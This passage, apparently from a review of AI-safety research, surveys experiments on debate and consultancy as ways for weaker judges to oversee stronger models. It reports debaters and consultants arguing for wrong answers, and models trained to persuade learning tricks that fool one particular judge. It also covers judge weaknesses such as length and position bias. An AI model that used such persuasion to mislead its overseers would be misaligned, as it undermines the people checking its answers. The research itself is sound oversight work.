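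But information alone cannot explain why judges are more accurate with debate than with consultancy, because both protocols use the same quotation checker. In Michael and colleagues' experiments, judges were 10 percentage points more accurate with debate, though they saw only 61% as much quoted text. Accuracy evidently depends on who chooses the passages, which the protocol determines.

In all three versions that Khan and colleagues tested, a model defending one side selects the passages. A comparison with a neutral search tool that picks passages of the same total length is missing. If a judge did as well with that tool, debate's benefit on QuALITY would come only from finding relevant text, which search can do with less computation. If the judge did better with debate, the extra points would be a gain from the procedure itself.

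### Equivalents in code, mathematics and science

Software can check a program by running it, just as it can check a quotation against the source text. In an example from *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a user wants a piece of the Django web framework to reject any value other than true or false. A coding agent adds a line that accepts only values found in the list "True, False". Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so 1 still gets through. The line looks right, and a quotation checker would confirm only that it is in the patch, but a test exposes the fault at once.

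Guo and colleagues gave the same weak reviewers different kinds of evidence about such patches. Organized but unchecked notes on what might be missing made reviewers quick to reject good patches as well as faulty ones. In a small development set, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the faulty patches but also rejected 86% of the good ones. With results from the official tests, five of six reviewers caught more faults and raised fewer false alarms on 122 new cases, and two reviewers classified every case correctly. However, those tests also defined which patches counted as faulty, so the results nearly gave reviewers the correct answers.

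Without the official tests, Guo and colleagues had a model write new ones and kept only those that failed on the original program. Combined with automatic checks for errors that the patch had introduced, these tests caught 76% of faulty patches but rejected 66% of good ones. Most of the false alarms came from cases that the checks had left unresolved.

A debater can also give the judge something to check. In Elasky and colleagues' visible tasks, a critic could give an input that makes a program fail, or point to a square that breaks the pattern in a puzzle. This helps only if the judge does the check instead of trusting the critic, much as a verified label helps only if the judge reads it.

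For mathematics, Khan and colleagues suggest giving debaters access to simulators. Proof assistants such as Lean go further by checking every step of an argument, once someone has translated it into a formal language. Given a complete formal proof, the judge has little to decide except whether it proves the theorem in question.

Verified quotation is harder to apply to science. Khan and colleagues propose grounding debates about physics in experimental data, but they leave open whether quotation would still work when the evidence is a whole published literature, and they note that a model may have knowledge it cannot cite. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) adapts the tagging format to factual disputes by having debaters attach a web address to each piece of evidence. A judge can then find the passage, but the passage may be wrong. This problem doesn't arise with QuALITY,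 where whatever a story says about its characters is true.

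## Experiments on rounds, rebuttals, questioning and argument length

A quotation checker can check debaters' quotations against a story, but it can't stop them from being vague about their own claims. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into such vagueness at OpenAI in 2019, when they staged debates between people about tricky physics puzzles. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, and the other used any means available to argue for a wrong one. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

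The early debates had few rules and did not work reliably, even when motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater would ignore an awkward question, pretend not to understand it, or reply with a new question. Barnes and Christiano therefore had the debaters pick one disputed claim after each round and argue only about that claim in the next, which left the judge with one small claim to decide at the end. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguous words.

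### Cross-examination

Suppose an AI debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It says that three lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 if the opponent disputes the first count, or 5 and 7 if the opponent disputes the second. It has counted 5 twice, but the next round covers only one range, and each count is correct on its own if "between" includes the endpoints.

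An opponent can explain this trick in a sentence. In the physics debates, however, "the iceberg's displacement" could mean the displacement of the ice alone or of the ice and the air bubble inside it, and honest debaters struggled to explain the difference within the length limit.

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano proposed cross-examination as a remedy. Each debater may question a copy of the other from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has seen nothing later, so it cannot fit its answer to the current dispute. In the example, the opponent would ask a copy of the debater whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says no, that range holds only one prime, and the opponent disputes the claim that it holds two. If the copy says yes, the opponent disputes the addition, because 5 falls in both ranges. If the debater later switches meanings, the opponent can show the judge the copy's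 answer. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes up the judge's time only when a debater quotes from it.

Human debaters can't be copied for cross-examination, so Barnes and Christiano devised a substitute. When an answer surprised the opponent, the debaters returned to the round that the question was about, settled the answer and replayed the debate from there. They reported that cross-examination looked promising in several examples. By then, however, they had replaced statistical comparisons with quick trials among themselves, and there is no controlled measurement of how much cross-examination changes judge accuracy.

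### One and two rounds with human judges

Controlled figures exist for simpler changes, such as adding arguments and then replies. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about QuALITY stories. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question. Unlike the judges in later hidden-text experiments, they could look at the story, but 90 seconds is not enough time to read 5,000 words.

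Depending on the question, judges had the story alone, the story and the quotations, or the story, the quotations and the arguments. The researchers had picked each wrong answer because it had misled hurried readers, tempted careful readers, or both, and they reported accuracy separately for these three kinds of wrong answer.

| Whom the wrong answer had tempted | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
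|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and careful readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points. With the arguments added, accuracy was 2 to 5 points lower than with quotations alone, and Parrish and colleagues concluded that the arguments had no clear benefit. They suggested this was because the writers worked independently, so nobody pointed out the flaws in the argument for the wrong answer. Distrust may also have contributed. Of 91 judges surveyed, 21 said they had decided to ignore the arguments, although these judges were no more or less accurate than the others.

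The team next added replies, in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Ten writers wrote counter-arguments to the existing arguments. The team also used better judges, the top 16 of 32 from a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes per verdict. Each judge gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the counter-arguments, and could abstain from either.

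Counter-arguments did not make judges more accurate. Judges who saw arguments were right 72.8% of the time after the opening round and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. Judges who saw no arguments were right 74.8% of the time on both their first and second verdicts. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The researchers then changed the bonuses so that judges could expect to earn more by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure. The share of correct verdicts rose from 60.6% to 64.7% after judges saw the counter-arguments. But it rose almost as much, from 63.3% to 66.7%, when judges saw no arguments, so most of the improvement probably came from looking at the question a second time.

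Bad writing does not seem to explain the result. When Parrish and colleagues rated a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments, each type averaged above 7 out of 10. At least 85% of the counter-arguments clearly responded to the argument they were meant to rebut. The researchers suspected that the cause was some of the questions, such as those about a story's mood, where a writer can make a reasonable case for either answer. They thought debate might still help with highly technical tasks.

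Differences in the comparison groups help reconcile these null results with Khan and colleagues' gain of nearly 28 points. Khan and colleagues compared judges who saw a debate with judges who had no evidence, so the gain includes any benefit from the quotations. Parrish and colleagues gave both groups the quotations and let both look at the story.

### Up to six rounds with language models

Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds on 400 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as both debaters. Language-model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo remained an accurate judge in longer debates, but GPT-3.5 became markedly less accurate after the second round. The researchers still used three rounds in their main experiments so that debaters could criticize each other in round two and defend themselves in round three.

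According to the 2018 argument, GPT-3.5 should have gained more accuracy from extra rounds than GPT-4-Turbo, but it lost accuracy. Khan and colleagues inferred that the debater with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive as a debate goes on. But they also found that the GPT-4-Turbo model selecting the arguments gave that debater a lower chance of winning with each round. Perhaps the wrong side became more persuasive only to weaker judges. The selecting model may also just have become more confident on questions where it already favored the right answer.

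Judges in consultancy became more accurate with more rounds. Consultants became less persuasive whichever answer they defended, so their persuasiveness must have fallen more when they defended wrong answers. Khan and colleagues suggest that judges who have asked more questions are less inclined to agree with the consultant.

Extra debate turns made no significant difference on mathematics problems. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) compared debates of two and four turns on 100 grade-school word problems, with GPT-4o-mini as judge. They measured how much better a debater scores by defending the right answer than the wrong one, rather than accuracy. A perfect judge would produce a score of 2, and a judge who always gave each answer a 50% chance would produce 0. All the debate formats scored between 1.37 and 1.42, while the unaided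 judge scored 1.24. By the study's formula, a score of 1.42 means the judge gave the right answer an average probability of 86%, and 1.24 means 81%.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that earlier debate experiments, including Kenton and colleagues' 2024 comparison, also found no effect from changing the number of turns. Elasky and colleagues found that, in visible tasks, rebuttals added nothing after a first critique.

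### Questions from the judge

Khan and colleagues also tested interactive debate, in which the judge can comment or ask a question after each round, and both debaters see it. Human judges were equally accurate with and without the chance to ask questions, even though asking ought to help because judges know what they are unsure about. Language-model judges became less accurate when GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions.

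Debaters were probably not ignoring the questions. The debater with the right answer failed to address the judge's question in only 5% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict. Some of those debates had no questions, so the share for interactive debates may be about twice as high, which is still small. A question can also help the wrong side by revealing what the judge doubts.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found a much larger drop with questioning. When the judge read a single one-sided argument, the score was 1.23, about the same as for the unaided judge. When the judge could question the AI system, as in consultancy, the score fell to between 0.28 and 0.37. The researchers concluded that conversation makes a judge, or at least GPT-4o-mini, easier to manipulate. But they also gave the consultants different instructions, telling them that it did not matter whether their answer or arguments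 were correct, which may explain some of the drop.

Extra rounds of questioning did not help in this study either, although they had helped in Khan and colleagues' consultancies. The type of task may explain the difference. A consultant who has read a hidden story knows facts that a good question can bring out. In a word problem, the judge already has all the facts, so more questioning mostly gives the consultant more chances to persuade.

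These results are weak evidence about cross-examination, because a debater who answers the judge has seen the whole debate and can choose the most convenient answer. Cross-examination is designed to prevent this by questioning a copy of the debater that does not know how the debate has developed.

### Speaking order

Debaters can write each round at the same time, without seeing each other's arguments for that round, or they can take turns. When they take turns, the second speaker has an advantage because they can answer the first speaker's latest argument, and their own closing argument goes unanswered.

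*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of speaking order in debates between four models on 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. Each pair of models held 290 debates in which they took turns, so a judge with no preference would have chosen the second speaker about 145 times, give or take 17. The second speaker won far more often than that in five of the six pairings, all except OpenAI's o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

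The experiment shows a bias but cannot show a loss of accuracy, because its questions had no right answers. Such a bias would reduce accuracy mainly in close cases, and there may not have been many, since the judge chose the same side 85.9% of the time on average when it saw the same question debated repeatedly in this format, whichever models were debating. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, whose problems did have right answers, found no significant difference between debaters taking turns and writing simultaneously.

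People may have the opposite bias. In Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues' detective-story debates, people were right more often when the truthful side spoke first. Barnes and Christiano had also worried that a dishonest debater who goes first could frame the problem misleadingly, so that the honest debater has to spend its turns attacking that framing. If the direction of the bias depends on the judge, no fixed speaking order can prevent it with every judge.

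Most researchers avoid the problem by having debaters write simultaneously. Carro and colleagues did this in their 2026 study because of the bias they had found in 2025. Simultaneous writing also lets them show each debate to the judge twice, with the two sides swapped, which wouldn't work if one argument replied to the other. Swapping is still necessary because a judge may favor an answer based on whether it is labeled A or B. Khan and colleagues found this bias in their language-model judges, most strongly in GPT-3.5. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict after a swap while remaining more than 98% confident.

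### Argument length

Judges tend to prefer longer arguments. In Parrish and colleagues' one-round study, every 10 extra words in an argument made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported, and every extra quotation added 4.2 points. The preference gave neither side a general advantage, because arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long.

Khan and colleagues tested whether language models prefer longer arguments by telling Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, debaters who wrote more had higher ratings. Some of this preference may be reasonable, since a longer argument has room for more evidence, but it made experiments hard to interpret. When a debater revised its argument after criticism, the argument usually got longer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether it won more debates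 because it was better or because it was longer.

They solved this by asking debaters for 100 words and rejecting any argument shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. The limit mostly prevents one side from winning on length, and there is little sign that the exact word count matters to human judges. In one human trial, arguments had either 80 to 110 words or 300 to 350. Across all their human trials with GPT-4 debaters, which also varied the instructions and the method of selecting arguments, accuracy in debates without questions stayed between 86% and 92%.

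### Why the format has mattered so little

Khan and colleagues mainly blame the debaters, who often chose their quotations poorly or repeated earlier ones, and so added little in extra rounds. Better debaters might therefore make better use of long debates. But judges in Parrish and colleagues' experiment gained nothing from the second round, even though the human writers had passed a qualifying test, received good ratings for their arguments and responded to each other.

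Longer debates may also confuse judges. Confusion could explain why GPT-3.5 did worse as the transcript grew, but not why GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate without improving. In three-round debates with human judges, Khan and colleagues attributed only 9% of wrong verdicts to a confusing debate.

The best-supported explanation, at least for reading comprehension, is that the decisive evidence usually comes out in the first round. In Parrish and colleagues' one-round study, quotations raised accuracy but arguments did not. This explanation would also account for Khan and colleagues' opposite results for debate and consultancy. In a debate, both sides present their best passages at once. A consultant defending a wrong answer withholds the damaging passages, so a judge needs several rounds to draw them out or to notice that the consultant is avoiding something.

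There are exceptions, such as the debate about Teena, whose outcome depended on a reply. None of the 16 judges who answered Khan and colleagues' survey said they usually made up their minds after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful.

The questions may also have been too simple for extra rounds to matter. In the theory set out in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two systems take turns making short statements, and longer exchanges can settle more deeply layered questions. For example, a chess player can show that a move gives checkmate by pointing at the board, but showing that a move wins against every possible reply takes a longer exchange, in which the opponent picks a reply and the player answers it. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that their word problems were too easy to show such a benefit. Questions that one line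 of a story can settle are probably too easy as well.

Most of these experiments also did not require the extra rounds to narrow the dispute, although the 2018 design does. Khan and colleagues' judges read the whole transcript, so each round gave them more to weigh. Barnes and Christiano's debates did narrow the dispute from round to round, but they did not include a controlled comparison.

Later turns can matter more when they can end the dispute. Jiang and colleagues measured an average judge accuracy of 62.1% with disagreement resolution, which stops once the experts agree. This was about 13 points higher than with debate, though the protocol relies on honest experts. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training study, an extra debate turn helped more when the judge was weaker, which is closer to what the 2018 argument predicts.

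## Experiments on adding an opponent: debate against consultancy

Adding a second AI system to argue for the other answer has raised judges' accuracy much more than adding extra rounds, which has rarely helped. Khan and colleagues used the same judge model throughout and measured 48% accuracy unaided, 54% after consultancy and 76% after debate. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 played the consultants and the debaters. Consultancy recovered only about 13% of the performance gap, compared with 62% for debate.

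Debate still beat consultancy in a repeat of the comparison on 400 questions with several judge models. People also tend to judge more accurately after debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, for example, they scored 70.1% after debate and 60.0% after consultancy. But a 22-point lead over consultancy could mean either that debate works well or that consultancy works badly.

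### Why persuasive debaters help and persuasive consultants hurt

Khan and colleagues used best-of-N to make debaters and consultants more persuasive. The model that picked the best argument had no access to the story, so it selected arguments that would convince a judge who also lacked access, whether or not they were true.

In a tournament of 20 debaters, models were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. The judge was therefore more accurate when a strong debater argued against a copy of itself than when a weak debater did.

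Consultants defending wrong answers gained more from best-of-N than those defending correct ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers but poor at arguing for wrong ones, so they had more room to improve when defending wrong answers.

Some of the decline in accuracy follows from arithmetic. Consultants for opposing answers argue in separate conversations, so both can convince the judge, whereas only one of two opposing debaters can win. Suppose a judge hears 100 questions twice, once with a consultant for the right answer and once with a consultant for the wrong one. If the judge agrees with the consultant in 180 of the 200 conversations, it can at best accept all 100 right answers and reject 20 wrong ones, which gives 120 correct verdicts out of 200, or 60%.

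Arnesen and colleagues point out that Khan and colleagues' judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Because consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time, the judge's accuracy with those consultants could not have exceeded 60%, however good their arguments were.

Persuasiveness mattered less in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments. Choosing the best of four arguments made debaters more persuasive but did not significantly raise the judge's accuracy. On visible tasks, strong and weak debaters were about equally persuasive, and the judge was about equally accurate with either.

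### Is consultancy too easy to beat?

Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but they warned that consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues say more bluntly that the result shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

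A researcher who had worked on the consultancy experiments defended assigning sides at random in a comment on a forum post about baselines. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it, without supervising anything. Random assignment removes this advantage, so the judge's accuracy reflects how much it learned from the exchange. The researcher added that they personally had not meant random assignment as a practical way to get answers.

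This is a good reason to use random assignment when studying how much judges learn. It is less helpful to someone choosing between running a debate and asking one model, since a model will usually argue for the answer it thinks is right unless told otherwise.

### Letting the consultant choose

Fabien Roger's forum post *Open consultancy* (2024) proposed a stronger baseline. An AI expert picks an answer and argues for it, and training rewards the expert according to how likely the judge thinks that answer is to be correct. After training, users take the expert's choice as the final answer.

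This can work even if the expert is dishonest. If the expert knows it can make a more convincing case for the true answer than for the false one, it has to pick the truth to get the higher reward. But if the false answer is easier to defend, a dishonest expert can get the question wrong every time, whereas random assignment would still give the right answer half the time. Roger replies that anyone who knew the false answer was easier to defend should guess instead of asking an AI system.

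Open consultancy could even beat debate when the judge is erratic. In an invented example, arguments for the truth score 60 on average for convincingness and arguments for the falsehood score 55, but the judge's reaction to each argument varies at random with a standard deviation of 50. In a debate, a judge comparing one argument of each kind would choose the truth only about 53% of the time. In open consultancy, an expert that knows the averages but cannot predict the judge's reactions would always do better to argue for the truth, so it would choose the right side every time.

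One commenter disputed the example's assumption that an argument is equally convincing alone and beside its rival. A model can write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one of them might accept it. Seeing both lets the judge compare them. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better for very capable systems, but thought that only experiments could show when the difference starts to matter. Roger gave a 70% chance that open consultancy, with proper training, would beat debate on QuALITY.

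### Open consultancy against open debate

Kenton and colleagues ran a version of this comparison without training the consultant. They kept only those of their existing consultancy transcripts in which the consultant had argued for the answer it would have chosen. For what they called open debate, they reused the ordinary debates and marked the debater whose side matched the model's choice.

On hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did better with open consultancy.

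These results partly reflect how often the consultant was right. It was right 88% of the time on hidden-text tasks, 84% on visible-text tasks and 71% on questions with images. When the consultant is right this often, skepticism lowers overall accuracy unless the judge is very good at telling which answers to doubt. For example, if the consultant is right on 88 of 100 questions, a judge who wrongly doubts a tenth of those answers loses about 9 correct verdicts, and has to catch about 9 of the consultant's 12 errors to make up for them.

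The two protocols differed much more on questions where the model had chosen the wrong answer. Judges in open consultancy usually accepted the mistake. Judges in open debate caught it far more often, but they also rejected more right answers. Kenton and colleagues give more weight to the questions the model got wrong, because training on a judge's verdicts would reinforce any error the judge missed.

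In a later exchange with Kenton and colleagues, Roger said that open consultancy is a way to find out what a model believes and was never meant to catch the model's own mistakes. Roger most wanted to know whether a consultant trained to be as convincing as possible would keep choosing the answer it believes, or would learn to pick whichever answer is easier to argue for. Kenton and colleagues' experiments could not test this, because their consultants had no such training. Open consultancy has still caught on as a baseline. *Confirmation bias* (2025) starts from it and tests how various additions affect human judges.

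### Training debaters and consultants to win

Arnesen and colleagues did train their models to persuade, though they assigned the sides at random. They first trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on transcripts of earlier debates or consultancies, then had it practice against itself on QuALITY questions. At each of its turns, the model being trained wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each. Each version's score came from the judge's final confidence in that model's side. The researchers then used direct preference optimization to make the model more likely to write speeches like the higher-scoring one.

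The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts. Without this training, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, even before the consultant had learned to persuade. The researchers then kept the judge fixed while the debaters and consultants improved.

The training made both kinds of model more persuasive. Debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves rose from 31% to 67%, and consultants went from convincing the judge 36% of the time to about half the time. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points with the trained debaters, a highly significant gain, but did not rise with the trained consultants.

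Debaters and consultants learned to argue differently. Fully trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than they had at the start. Consultants quoted 70% fewer, though this figure varied so much between speeches that it was barely significant. In their second speech, 98% of the text consultants quoted was repeated from the first. Debaters who persuaded the judge also tended to persuade an untrained GPT-4o, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two judges' win rates. The correlation was only 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that they had learned tricks that worked on one particular judge.

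An opponent may discourage such tricks during training. A judge can spot a bare assertion more easily when it appears beside an argument with quotations.

### Seeing both sides or hearing replies

To find out which part of debate helps the judge, Arnesen and colleagues tested two protocols that fall between consultancy and debate. In ensembled consultancy, the judge assesses a separate one-sided case for each answer, and the researchers average the two assessments. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together. The table gives the same judge's accuracy on 433 questions, averaged over versions of the models from different stages of training. The last two columns split the questions by whether the debate model would have picked the right answer before it practised debating itself.

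| Protocol | All questions | Model would choose correctly | Model would choose wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beat single consultancy by 9 points. Giving the judge a case for each answer accounts for 4 of those points, and letting the judge read the two cases together accounts for another 3. At most 2 points come from anything that requires an opponent. Arnesen and colleagues concluded that the judge benefited more from seeing both sides' information than from refutation.

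The replies may explain little of even the last 2 points. When the researchers trained models for one-turn debates, which allow no replies, judges were as accurate as with two turns. A one-turn debate looks the same to the judge as double consultancy, and at the start of training judges were equally accurate with both. By halfway through, judges were more accurate with every version of the debate model than with any version of the consultant, and the difference was significant for all but the final consultant. The opponent seems to have helped mainly by changing what the model learned to write.

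Comparing this study with Khan and colleagues' gives a rough idea of how much a gullible judge contributed to the 22-point lead. Debate scored about the same in both, at 77% and 76%, so the gap was smaller here because single consultancy scored higher, at 68% with Arnesen and colleagues' trained judge compared with 54% with Khan and colleagues' judge. The judge may not explain all of that difference, since Arnesen and colleagues also used much weaker consultants and did not let the judge ask questions.

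### Measuring the reward for honesty

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think that judge accuracy is the wrong measure if the aim is to make AI systems honest. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI system picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered more than 90% of a sample of grade-school word problems, so judge accuracy under OpenTrust would also be above 90% on them. But OpenTrust involves no oversight, and the judge would believe a lie just as readily.

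Their alternative is the agent score difference, which measures how much better an AI system does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood:

agent score difference = log(p₁) − log(p₂)

Here p₁ is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the system argues for it, and p₂ is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the system argues for that instead. If p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero and the system gains nothing by being honest.

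When two copies of one model debate by writing at the same time, the judge reads the same transcript whichever copy is being scored. The two probabilities therefore add up to 1, and the new measure is equivalent to a measure of the judge's accuracy. In consultancy, the two probabilities come from separate conversations, so both can be high.

In their test on word problems, the researchers used a scoring rule that simplifies to 2(p₁ − p₂), which avoids infinite values. By this measure, the reward for honesty was somewhat higher in debate than with an unaided judge, and far lower in consultancy with questions.

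In debate, more persuasive models also benefited more from honesty, but there was no clear trend in consultancy. The models in this test lied because they were told to, and a model that chose to lie might argue differently.

The new measure reveals the flaw in OpenTrust, but it does not make ordinary consultancy a fairer baseline. If the consultant argues for each answer half the time, the judge's average probability of giving the right answer is ½ + (p₁ − p₂)/2, so the test's rule ranks protocols in the same order as that average. The unaided judge is a stricter comparison, and debate raised the probability of the right answer by only 3 to 5 points over it.

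### What an opponent adds with a fair baseline

Adding an opponent may not make a model judge more accurate when nothing is hidden from the judge. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known developments in science and technology, with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge. The judge's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy, and by a similar amount after debate. Human judges improved with debate but not with consultancy.

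The researchers also gave the model judge a true or false general belief about each topic before it saw any arguments. Debate tended to reinforce the belief the judge was given. Accuracy rose from 91% to 93% for judges with true beliefs and fell from 13% to 8% for judges with false ones. Consultancy moved both groups closer to 50%, from 92% to 75% with true beliefs and from 11% to 21% with false ones. Average accuracy ended up near 50% under both protocols, so the average doesn't show this difference.

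Double consultancy is a fairer test of the opponent's contribution, but few studies have included it. Jiang and colleagues found that letting two experts interact generally worked better than double consultancy, with one exception. In a preliminary test on programming problems, Elasky and colleagues found that a second independent case gave the judge no detectable benefit over single consultancy and made a smaller judge perform worse.

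On hidden-text questions, the best estimate of the gain from adding an opponent is 2 points, from Arnesen and colleagues. Nearly all of that gain came from questions the model itself would have answered wrongly, where debate beat double consultancy by 3.7 points, compared with 0.3 on the rest. The model would have been wrong on only about 147 questions, so 3.7 points is a difference of five or six verdicts for each version of the models. Still, the result fits Kenton and colleagues' finding that judges catch more of a model's mistakes when another debater argues against it. An opponent may therefore be worth more than 2 points to a supervisor who mainly wants to catch a stronger system's errors.

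## Experiments on improving a judge by voting, examples and training

Experimenters can get better verdicts from the same model judge by asking it each question several times, showing it finished debates with the right answers, or training it further. In 2024, Khan and colleagues tried all three methods on debates about QuALITY stories.

### Asking the same judge several times

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can return different verdicts on the same debate. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo reason step by step, set the randomness fairly high and took the majority verdict. Voting raised accuracy by 4 percentage points and removed 19% of the errors. Votes beyond the third added nothing.

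Those figures imply that the error rate fell from about 21% to 17%. If the judge had a 79% chance of being right on every question, and its votes were independent, three votes would have raised accuracy to 89% and seven to 96%. The actual gain was less than half as large and stopped at three votes, so the judge must repeat most of the remaining errors on nearly every vote. When neither debater quotes the decisive passage, or a misleading passage reliably fools the judge, every sample gives the same wrong answer and so does the majority. Voting lowers accuracy on questions where the judge is more likely to be wrong than right.

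This may be why voting lowered accuracy under consultancy by up to half a point. Suppose a judge accepts a right answer 95% of the time and rejects a wrong one only 15% of the time, for an average accuracy of 55%. Taking the majority of three independent votes amplifies the judge's tendency to agree with the consultant, so it accepts right answers 99% of the time but rejects wrong ones only 6% of the time, and the average falls to about 53%.

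In 2026, Carro and colleagues had panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies vote and found no significant benefit from a larger panel. Panels of three scored 53.8% after a debate and panels of seven scored 56.3%. This was a harsh test, because the researchers had again planted beliefs that judges rarely abandoned, and in half of the panels they deliberately gave most judges the false one.

Discussion after the debate helped only when the panel contained different models. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in mixed panels of seven, but fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven Claude copies. In the Claude panels, judges in the minority gave up right answers 16.5% of the time and wrong ones 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels, they gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time. The mixed judges also had different invented personalities, so the choice of models may not explain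 the whole difference.

### Position bias and overconfidence

Voting does not remove a judge's preference for whichever answer is labelled A. Khan and colleagues swapped the answers and asked the judge again, so that neither debater benefited from the label. A judge that always picked A would then score exactly 50%, but the swap does not make the judge better at choosing the correct answer. GPT-4-Base, which was not trained to follow instructions, always picked A, so the researchers could not use it for confidence estimates, although they expected its estimates to be better calibrated than GPT-4-Turbo's.

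GPT-4-Turbo's confidence was lower on average when a swap reversed its verdict, but it apparently stayed above 98% in about a quarter of these cases. The model was overconfident under every protocol the researchers tested.

Overconfidence matters to a supervisor who wants to accept the judge's clear verdicts and send the doubtful ones to a person. Khan and colleagues discarded GPT-4-Turbo's least confident verdicts. At every cutoff they set, the remaining verdicts were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. With consultancy, accuracy was not high even when they kept only a small share of the verdicts.

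Arnesen and colleagues needed reliable confidence estimates to reward their debaters, so they fine-tuned their GPT-4-Turbo judge on 851 debate and 760 consultancy transcripts. They trained it to predict each human judge's verdict and confidence, although about 10% of the human verdicts were wrong. On held-out validation transcripts, the fine-tuned judge was more accurate and better calibrated than before, for both debate and consultancy. The best confidence estimates came from the probability the model assigned to each debater's name rather than the percentage it wrote down.

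### Worked examples and fine-tuning

Khan and colleagues also put finished debates at the start of the judge's instructions, each followed by the letter of the right answer. Four examples raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by about 6 points. GPT-3.5 did not improve, and it got worse as the number of examples grew. Using more than four examples did not reliably help any judge.

The researchers expected debates that had fooled human judges to make better examples. They worked equally well with up to four examples, but GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy declined with more.

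Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 569 examples from Michael and colleagues' debates between people, after removing the human judge's last comment, which often gave away the verdict. Training the model to output only the letter of the right answer raised its accuracy to the level Claude 2.1 reached without examples. Its accuracy fell when it was trained to imitate the human judge's reasoning before answering.

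Khan and colleagues suspect that deliberation is difficult for language models, and that copying human reasoning stops them from learning to deliberate in a way that suits them. A simpler possibility is that the model learned to write explanations that sounded like a judge's without learning which considerations decided the case. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two possibilities. It also used a model from before developers routinely trained models to reason at length, so it is weak evidence about how a current model would respond to the same training.

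### Learning to judge or learning the task

A trained judge may have learned to assess arguments, or it may just have become better at answering the questions. To tell these apart, experimenters need to train a second judge that never sees a debate, as Ansh Radhakrishnan did in Anthropic's 2023 update.

Radhakrishnan trained a judge and the debaters at the same time, starting from versions of Claude 2. The debaters learned to persuade the judge, while the judge learned to predict the right answer from their arguments. A second judge, called "blind", learned from the same questions without the arguments. Radhakrishnan then tested both judges on 500 new questions.

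| Training step | Judge who reads the debate | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The judge who read the debates gained 4.6 points, while the blind judge gained none. These figures average over debaters of different strengths, so stronger debaters late in training do not explain the rise. The blind judge had no story to read, and memorized answers to other questions did not help, so the other judge must have improved by using the arguments better. The fully trained judge was also less easily swayed when one debater was stronger. But its accuracy did not clearly improve when both debaters were strong.

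The pattern is different when the judge can see the whole task. In *Beyond Risk Cues*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether YouTube videos promote scams. One debater argued that a video was a scam and the other argued that it was not, while software checked their quotations. The debaters and the judge came from the same small model, Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters, and received the same frames and text.

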